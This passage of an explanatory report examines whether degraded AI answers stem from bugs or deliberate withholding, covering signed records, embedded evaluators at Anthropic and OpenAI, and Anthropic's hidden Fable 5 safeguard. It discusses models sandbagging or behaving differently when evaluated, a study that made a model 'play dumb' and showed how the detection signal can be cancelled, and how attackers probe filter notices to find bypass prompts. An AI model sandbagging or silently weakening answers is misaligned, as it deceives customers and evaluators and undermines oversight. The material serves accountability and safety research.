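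Even a complete fingerprint is of little use to someone who doesn't know which code it represents. Cai and colleagues point out that the serving software would have to be open source and that customers would need a reliable way to get the correct fingerprints. With a closed system, an outsider could only confirm that the fingerprint hasn't changed. An independent auditor could read the private code and vouch for the fingerprint, and customers would then have to trust the auditor and the chip maker instead of the provider. The check still wouldn't expose bugs in the certified software, such as the one that deleted Claude Code's earlier reasoning, because it only confirms that this software is running.

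### Signed records, change logs and whistleblowers

Cai and colleagues also call for providers to publish exact model versions, including any compression. A provider could go further and attach a signed record to each answer, with the model version, the effort setting, the number of reasoning tokens, a fingerprint of the full prompt and any decision by a safeguard. The signature would prove that the record came from the provider and hasn't been altered since, but not that its contents are true.

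Such records would have settled part of the dispute over the 6,852 Claude Code sessions by showing whether the software followed the customer's effort setting on each request. In the Fable 5 case, an accurate record would have shown customers which of their requests triggered the rule.

Signed records also make a lie easier to prove. A provider that quietly weakens answers can later say it never promised full effort, but if it signed "full effort, no safeguard", internal logs can disprove that specific claim. If attested software writes the record automatically, the provider can't falsify it without changing the software's fingerprint. To prevent later deletions, the provider can publish a fingerprint of each day's complete set of records.

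However, records contain only what their designers thought to include. During the caching bug, the model version and effort setting would have looked normal. Only a field showing how much of its earlier reasoning the model received would have exposed the fault. Publishing safeguard decisions also helps people who want to evade the safeguards, since they can keep rewording a request until the record shows no intervention. A provider could reduce this risk by giving customers sealed records that only an auditor can open.

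A change log lists what the provider altered and when. If quality drops on the date of an entry, investigators can check that change first. Together AI's public log confirmed that it had replaced an older Mistral model. But a provider can omit entries, and staff may write an honest entry without having noticed a harmful effect. An entry for the caching change would probably have described it as a way to resume sessions faster. Internal logs are more useful for judging intent, especially if they include the test results that staff saw before approving a change. Anthropic's tests of medium effort, for example, showed that it had foreseen a small loss of quality.

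Whistleblowers can supply the same kind of evidence without the provider's cooperation. A leaked message in which a manager proposed weaker answers may show the purpose more directly than any test could. But the employee who leaks it takes a serious personal risk and may know only one team's part in the decision. Documents that others can check are stronger evidence than recollections. If no whistleblower comes forward, that is only weak evidence that the provider isn't withholding deliberately, because few people may know about a hidden rule. It is also no evidence against an ordinary fault, since employees can't report a bug that nobody at the company has noticed.

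### Auditors inside the company

An auditor working inside the provider could examine many of these records together, including the code, the prompts, the tests before release and the discussions about them. Companies have recently begun to admit such auditors, mainly to assess the risks of advanced models.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had started receiving this access. Anthropic said some safety information is too sensitive to publish, so it wants evaluators to see it and report reasoned conclusions. It also said evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess.

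OpenAI followed in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Two of them published their own accounts, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Some of the terms for METR at Anthropic come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) and from Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*:

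| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team or duration | Six people | Six weeks from early December | Six people for four months |
| Subject | Risks from Anthropic's models | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' controls |
| Access | Internal tools, company equipment and workspace | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and transcripts | Training, evaluations and internal use, within agreed limits |
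| Publication | No veto by Anthropic | Transluce controls its report, but can't publish results on internal-only models | Public reports, including the conditions of the work |
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them for certain sensitive findings | OpenAI can request them for non-public information | Apollo can explain publicly how its work was limited |

Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and approves the staff. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

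These terms fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access he had announced, and Transluce writes that its access is "not comparable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the pilot doesn't meet Altman's commitment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reported in September that OpenAI's earlier principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay can protect the public from a safety flaw, but in a case of withholding it would also let a provider remove the evidence before customers could check it.

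These assignments are more relevant to sandbagging than to whether paying customers get the model and effort they were promised. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the finished model isn't enough, partly because models may notice that they are being evaluated. Assessors inside the company can compare a model's behaviour in formal tests with its behaviour in training and everyday internal use, where it may have less reason to hold back. Reading the model's raw reasoning can also help, if the model writes down that it is underperforming.

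Critics doubt that the auditors are independent enough. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that an accountant with similar social ties to AI companies would be disqualified from auditing them. METR had disclosed those ties itself. The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, because access that depends on the provider's goodwill is least secure when an auditor is about to report something damaging.

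METR has gained some freedom to publish. According to its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies in an earlier pilot had no right to approve METR's industry-wide report, although some previous agreements had required company approval. But METR warned that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI is speeding up the company's own research, shows how redactions work in practice. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and conducted about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, which discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.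 Anthropic said it did so because the information "could accelerate other AI developers", the same concern it had given for the hidden rule in Fable 5.

METR was free to publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and tell readers which conclusions depended on them. It listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers still have to trust its interpretation, and METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. In November, a British House of Commons committee asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland replied in a letter of 4 December, declining to provide the full report or the missing information and accepting that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026).

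## What uncertainty about the cause does to trust and accountability

When outsiders can't check a provider's explanation for poor answers, they can blame a policy for what was a fault or bad luck, or they can accept "it was a bug" when the provider had chosen to weaken the answers.

### Who pays for each mistake

A provider falsely accused of deliberate withholding loses customers, and its engineers waste time looking for a rule that doesn't exist. Customers are also worse off if they give up a good tool. Misplaced trust harms customers who keep paying for weakened answers, and anyone who relies on their work. These people seldom complain because they don't know the answers were weakened, so nobody can count how often trust is misplaced.

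How much evidence people need before they act depends on these costs. Let p be the probability of a policy, A the cost of acting on a false suspicion and M the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is worthwhile if pM is greater than (1 − p)A, which means

p > A / (A + M)

Suppose that staying with a service that deliberately withholds is four times as bad for a customer as switching unnecessarily. The customer should then switch once the probability of deliberate withholding exceeds 20%. A regulator who thinks a wrongful fine is nine times as bad as a missed violation should wait until that probability exceeds 90%. Customers can therefore reasonably leave on evidence that would not justify a fine.

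### Suspicions that turn out to be false

Reddit is a rare case where people can find out whether their suspicion was right. The site shadowbans some users, which means it secretly hides everything they post. Their posts still appear in one little-known forum, r/ShadowBan, where a program replies with the account's status. Suchow, Burton and Ashrafimoghari (2023), in *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories*, treated each post there as a suspicion and searched public logs covering the decade after the forum opened in 2011. They found 94,173 suspicions from 52,539 users. Only 3,247 of the suspicions (3.4%) were correct, meaning that Reddit had shadowbanned the user.

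That figure probably overstates how wrong people were. Reddit also secretly removes individual posts by users it hasn't shadowbanned. Someone who lost a post this way was wrong about being shadowbanned but right that Reddit was hiding something. The count also includes people who posted for other reasons and leaves out anyone who had never heard of the forum.

In 2021 the researchers also asked 500 users why they had suspected a shadowban. The most common reason was that their posts had received less attention than expected (16%). Others had noticed that a post (10.6%) or a comment (6.2%) was missing, and 5.5% thought they had written something controversial. A few could not comment (2.7%) or chat (2.2%). Suchow and colleagues write that some of the reported problems were technical glitches that users mistook for a shadowban, but they don't identify which. The trouble with commenting and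 chatting is a likely example, because a shadowban normally lets people keep writing but hides what they write from others.

Users of other platforms rely on similar signs. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which 44% of users who believed they had been shadowbanned had noticed a drop in engagement, and 42% had looked for their posts from a second account. Checking from a second account gives much better evidence because it works like a paired test. A drop in engagement, like a run of bad answers from a language model, is real but has many possible causes.

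AI customers have no program that gives them the truth, and their own standards change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and can pick a winner, declare a tie or vote that both are bad. The analysis included only pairs of models with fixed versions. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes for the same pair rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. For the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

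The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. (Each "voter" is a network address, so may be several people.) Chen and colleagues think that better models raised everyone's expectations. Voters' preferences between two models were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A customer's complaint that a model has got worse is therefore weak evidence that it changed. It would be much stronger evidence if the model now lost to an unchanged rival it used to beat.

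### When the provider is the only witness

Most suspicions on Reddit were false, which might tempt a company to deny them all. If Reddit had told everyone on r/ShadowBan that they were not shadowbanned, it would have been right 96.6% of the time, but it would also have given 3,247 false answers to people who had correctly worked out what was happening and would have had no way to prove it.

Kelley Cotter calls a related problem "black box gaslighting" in *Shadowbanning is not a thing*. Because people assume that a platform knows its own algorithms best, the platform can make users doubt what they have observed and make their criticism seem less credible. Cotter developed the idea from interviews with 17 Instagram influencers and from online discussions of shadowbanning.

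Platforms' usual replies to accusations of shadowbanning are hard to refute because they are often true. According to EastMojo's *What is shadowbanning* (2022), platforms have blamed technical glitches, dull posts or chance, and have based their denials on a narrow definition of shadowbanning from 2001. *Revealing The Secret Power* (2024) notes that Twitter used to deny the practice but began to acknowledge it in its 2024 terms of service.

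Seventeen interviews can show how such a dispute works, but not how often platforms' denials are false. The word "gaslighting" also suggests an attempt to mislead, but a company that contradicts a user may be right. Cotter's more useful point is that the platform's account is also partial and that users' observations have value. Anthropic said something similar after the Claude Code faults, when it said that users who sent feedback or posted reproducible examples had made it possible to find and fix the problems.

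### What a denial is worth

A denial is evidence only if a withholding provider would be less likely to make it than an honest one. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 20% chance that a provider is withholding, and that any honest provider would deny it. If 90% of withholding providers would deny it too, a denial lowers the probability only to about 18%. If heavy penalties for lying meant that only 10% would deny it, a denial would lower the probability to about 2%. Such penalties therefore benefit honest providers by making their denials more credible.

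In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models, and in June it released Fable 5 with the hidden rule. The April statement may have been true at the time, because it concerned complaints about earlier models. But customers could easily have read "never" as a promise, and they now have reason to trust Anthropic's next denial less. Other providers may also lose credibility, since customers now know that such a rule is technically possible and that a large company was willing to use one.

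Anthropic itself had disclosed the rule, and a less open company might conclude from the protests that saying nothing is safer. Social media platforms have a similar incentive. Kojah, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that shadowbanning is less risky for platforms than removing content because it is hard to detect or confirm.

### Weak or restricted?

Evaluators have a similar problem when a model scores low on a test of dangerous abilities. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) deliberately lowered a small model's scores to see whether its mistakes would resemble those of a naturally weaker model. They trained a LoRA adapter on answers from a smaller model in the same family, and varied the adapter's strength. On multiple-choice reasoning questions, the score came within about 2 points of targets set at 80% and 60% of the original.

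The weakened model could be recognized by its mistakes on some tasks but not on others. On multiple-choice questions, up to 97% of the new errors fell on a single letter, while none of the ordinary models in the comparison chose any letter even 30% of the time. When the weakened model called software tools, however, its errors closely resembled the weaker model's. Gan and colleagues also found that someone who knew about the preference for one letter could cancel it, so that counting letters no longer identified the weakened model. A model that makes natural-looking mistakes may therefore still have the ability it appears to lack.

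Visible restrictions complicate testing too, but evaluators can allow for them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes two ways that Vals AI, a testing company, scored Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% and came second when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's filters had blocked. It scored 55.56% and came 94th when every refusal counted as a failure. Vals AI could publish both results because it knew which questions the filters had blocked. If the filters had silently weakened those answers instead, Vals AI would have had one lower score and no way to explain it.

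Outside evaluators testing how much Fable 5 could speed up AI development would have had to give it the kinds of task that triggered the hidden rule. They would then have underestimated the ability that worried Anthropic.

According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, many AI safety researchers were very reluctant to use the model because, if an experiment failed, they could not have told whether the idea was bad or the model had held back.

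### The dispute over hidden safeguards

The case for hiding a safeguard is that attackers learn by trial and error. If a notice appears whenever a filter catches a request, an attacker can reword the request until no notice appears. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that the UK AI Security Institute used this kind of feedback to find prompts that reliably got past Anthropic's filters.

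A rough calculation shows how much a notice helps an attacker find where a safeguard takes effect. Suppose the attacker writes 1,000 versions of a request, ranging from harmless to clearly forbidden, and a filter catches every version beyond a certain point. If the filter gives a notice each time, the attacker can find that point in ten tries by testing the middle version and halving the range each time. If the safeguard instead silently lowers the success rate from 80% to 60%, the attacker needs about 36 tasks at each of the ten steps for an 80% chance of spotting the drop, even if they already know the normal rate. Hiding the safeguard therefore makes the search much slower but doesn't prevent it.

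A provider with a visible filter therefore has to make it broader, so that small changes in wording don't get past it, and a broader filter also catches more harmless requests. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, accepts this as Anthropic's real reason for hiding the rule and thinks the company wanted to affect as few customers as possible. The visible filters on other subjects do catch harmless requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that soon after the release, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model.

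If hidden safeguards work better, it is unclear why Anthropic used visible filters for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could be at least as dangerous. Hiding a filter also prevents customers from reporting its mistakes. One commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* had been moved to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published preprint, and the work was good enough that they would have missed the switch without the notice. Visible filters can also become more precise over time. In August 2026, an update reduced biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

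Goldman reported that critics felt a tool should either do what the customer asks or say that it won't. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned". The critics' best argument is that the rule could make even customers it would never have affected distrust the model's answers. Mowshowitz imagines that customers worry about 3% of their requests, a hundred times the share that Anthropic expected the rule to affect, and suspect sabotage whenever an answer about machine learning looks odd. He thinks that openly restricting ten times as many requests would do less damage. His numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured how far the suspicion spread.

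The critics' position also has a weakness. Every provider shapes its models in ways that customers can't see. Training makes models avoid violent or sexual material, for example, and may hold back other abilities that even the developer doesn't know about. If every such influence required a notice, nearly every answer would carry one, so critics have to say which influences should require it. Some critics also objected to the restriction itself, and a notice wouldn't resolve that objection. Willison welcomed the visible version but wrote that it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

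Anthropic's aims were also disputed. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that, after the protests, the company added national security to its earlier concern about less careful developers, saying it didn't want Claude to help foreign adversaries optimise their chips. Lambert suspected that the main aim was to protect Anthropic's lead over competitors. The same rule could serve all three aims, so it doesn't show which mattered most.

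Anthropic had in effect tried a compromise by announcing the rule in general but not telling customers when it applied. It later called this the wrong trade-off. Under the new policy, customers using the API, the interface for other companies' software, would get a refusal with a reason. Lambert praised the quick change but wrote that it did not fully repair the broken trust.

### A specification for the whole system

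*Notes on Inference Integrity*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the Fable 5 rule exposed a gap in how AI companies make promises. Several companies publish a specification of how their models should behave. Anthropic's, Claude's Constitution, says Claude should help as well as it can or make clear where it is falling short, "rather than deceptively sandbagging". But the constitution guides the model's training, while the Fable 5 rule acted later, as the model was answering, and plausibly made the service do what the constitution tells the model not to do.

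Forethought worries that companies could use the same technique for other purposes. A classifier could make an otherwise impartial model favour a company or government only on certain subjects, or only when talking to members of one political party. Governments could also pressure providers to do this, as they have pressured social media companies to hide or promote certain kinds of speech.

One proposal is that companies pledge not to use undisclosed interventions that alter or weaken answers under certain conditions. They should disclose any permitted interventions prominently, and employees should feel free to blow the whistle if a company breaks the pledge. Companies should also either apply their model specifications to the whole service or publish a separate "system spec" that describes how the model, filters and prompts behave together.

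The system spec is the stronger part of the proposal, because customers use the whole service. The pledge would have covered the Fable 5 rule if a mention deep in a long document didn't count as disclosure. It would not have covered the cut in Claude Code's default effort, which Anthropic had announced and which applied to all customers who kept the default. Outsiders also can't verify a pledge any more easily than a denial. Forethought admits that the protection would be "rather weak" at first and wants third parties to check compliance later.

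### Assigning responsibility when the cause is unclear

Existing laws offer four ways to hold a company responsible without first proving what it was thinking:

| Approach | What someone has to show | Does it cover weakened AI answers today? |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to disclose restrictions, as in Article 17 of the EU Digital Services Act | The company restricted something and gave no reasons | Not clearly, because the article concerns users' own content |
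| Deception law, as in Section 5 of the US FTC Act | A misleading claim or omission that matters to customers | Yes |
| Strict liability, as in US vehicle-emissions rules | The product doesn't meet the standard | No, this is an analogy |
| Burden on the provider to explain | A large, repeatable disparity | Not as a general rule |

Article 17 applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. If they remove or demote a post because they consider it illegal or against their terms, they must give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons. The law's preamble explicitly mentions shadow banning. Services don't have to give notice when they restrict deceptive, high-volume commercial content, such as spam. Lawmakers defined this exception narrowly instead of letting each company decide which restrictions need no notice.

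Unlike a hidden post, a weakened answer is written by the provider's own system. A customer could argue that weakening answers to prompts that break the provider's terms suspends part of the service, which Article 17 also covers. But the customer would first have to show that the AI service counts as a hosting service. The EU's AI Act comes closer by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A general warning like the one in the Fable 5 system card might satisfy that duty even if customers never learned which answers had been weakened.

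Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices and has no exception for AI. To prove deception, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, has to show that a claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. In *FTC v. AT&T Mobility*, the agency accused the carrier of slowing data speeds for customers on "unlimited" plans without adequately telling them. AT&T agreed in 2019 to pay $60 million. The case depended on the difference between what AT&T had promised and what it did, so its reasons for slowing the connections mattered less.

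The launch of Fable 5 shows how such an argument could work for AI. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Anthropic used its launch post to list three subjects that its filters covered and to promise that users would be informed whenever a weaker model answered, but didn't mention the hidden rule. A critic could call that a misleading omission. Anthropic could reply that the system card disclosed the rule, and that the promise was literally true because the rule didn't switch models. The outcome would depend on what an ordinary customer would have understood.

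Deception law also makes honest denials more credible, because a false one can have legal consequences. The FTC can demand internal documents before it sues, which gives it evidence that customers lack. The law's main limitation is that a company can avoid trouble by promising little. If a provider says only that quality may vary, a customer who gets worse answers will struggle to identify a broken promise. Customers also can't sue under the FTC Act, though many state consumer laws let them sue.

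US emissions regulators define a defeat device mainly by its effect, which is to make emission controls less effective in normal driving. Carmakers have to declare any such device and justify it, for example as necessary to protect the engine. A carmaker that sells cars that differ from the certified design breaks the law whether or not it meant to. A similar rule for AI would remove the dispute over whether a drop in performance was a fault or a policy, and would give providers a strong reason to look for bugs such as the one in Claude Code's cache.

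But emissions have a limit in grams per mile, while answer quality has no agreed standard, so strict liability could punish a provider for a reasonable change that some customers disliked. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require proof of fault. But it compensates people for injury, damaged property and lost private data, so a company that merely received mediocre code could not use it.

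The remaining approach is to make the provider explain a disparity that an outsider has proved, much as US courts do in some discrimination cases. A customer would need to find a large drop in performance tied to one trigger and reproduce it on new tasks. The provider would then have to use logs or test results to show what caused the drop. An honest provider could clear itself by showing the bug and the date of the fix.

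No general rule gives AI customers this right today, but the same EU directive contains a version of it. Once an injured person has made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can try to rebut this. Extending such a rule to weakened answers would require a high threshold of evidence from the customer, because thousands of customers run tests and some will find a drop by chance. Providers would also object to revealing how their safeguards work, but they could show the details to an independent assessor instead of the customer.
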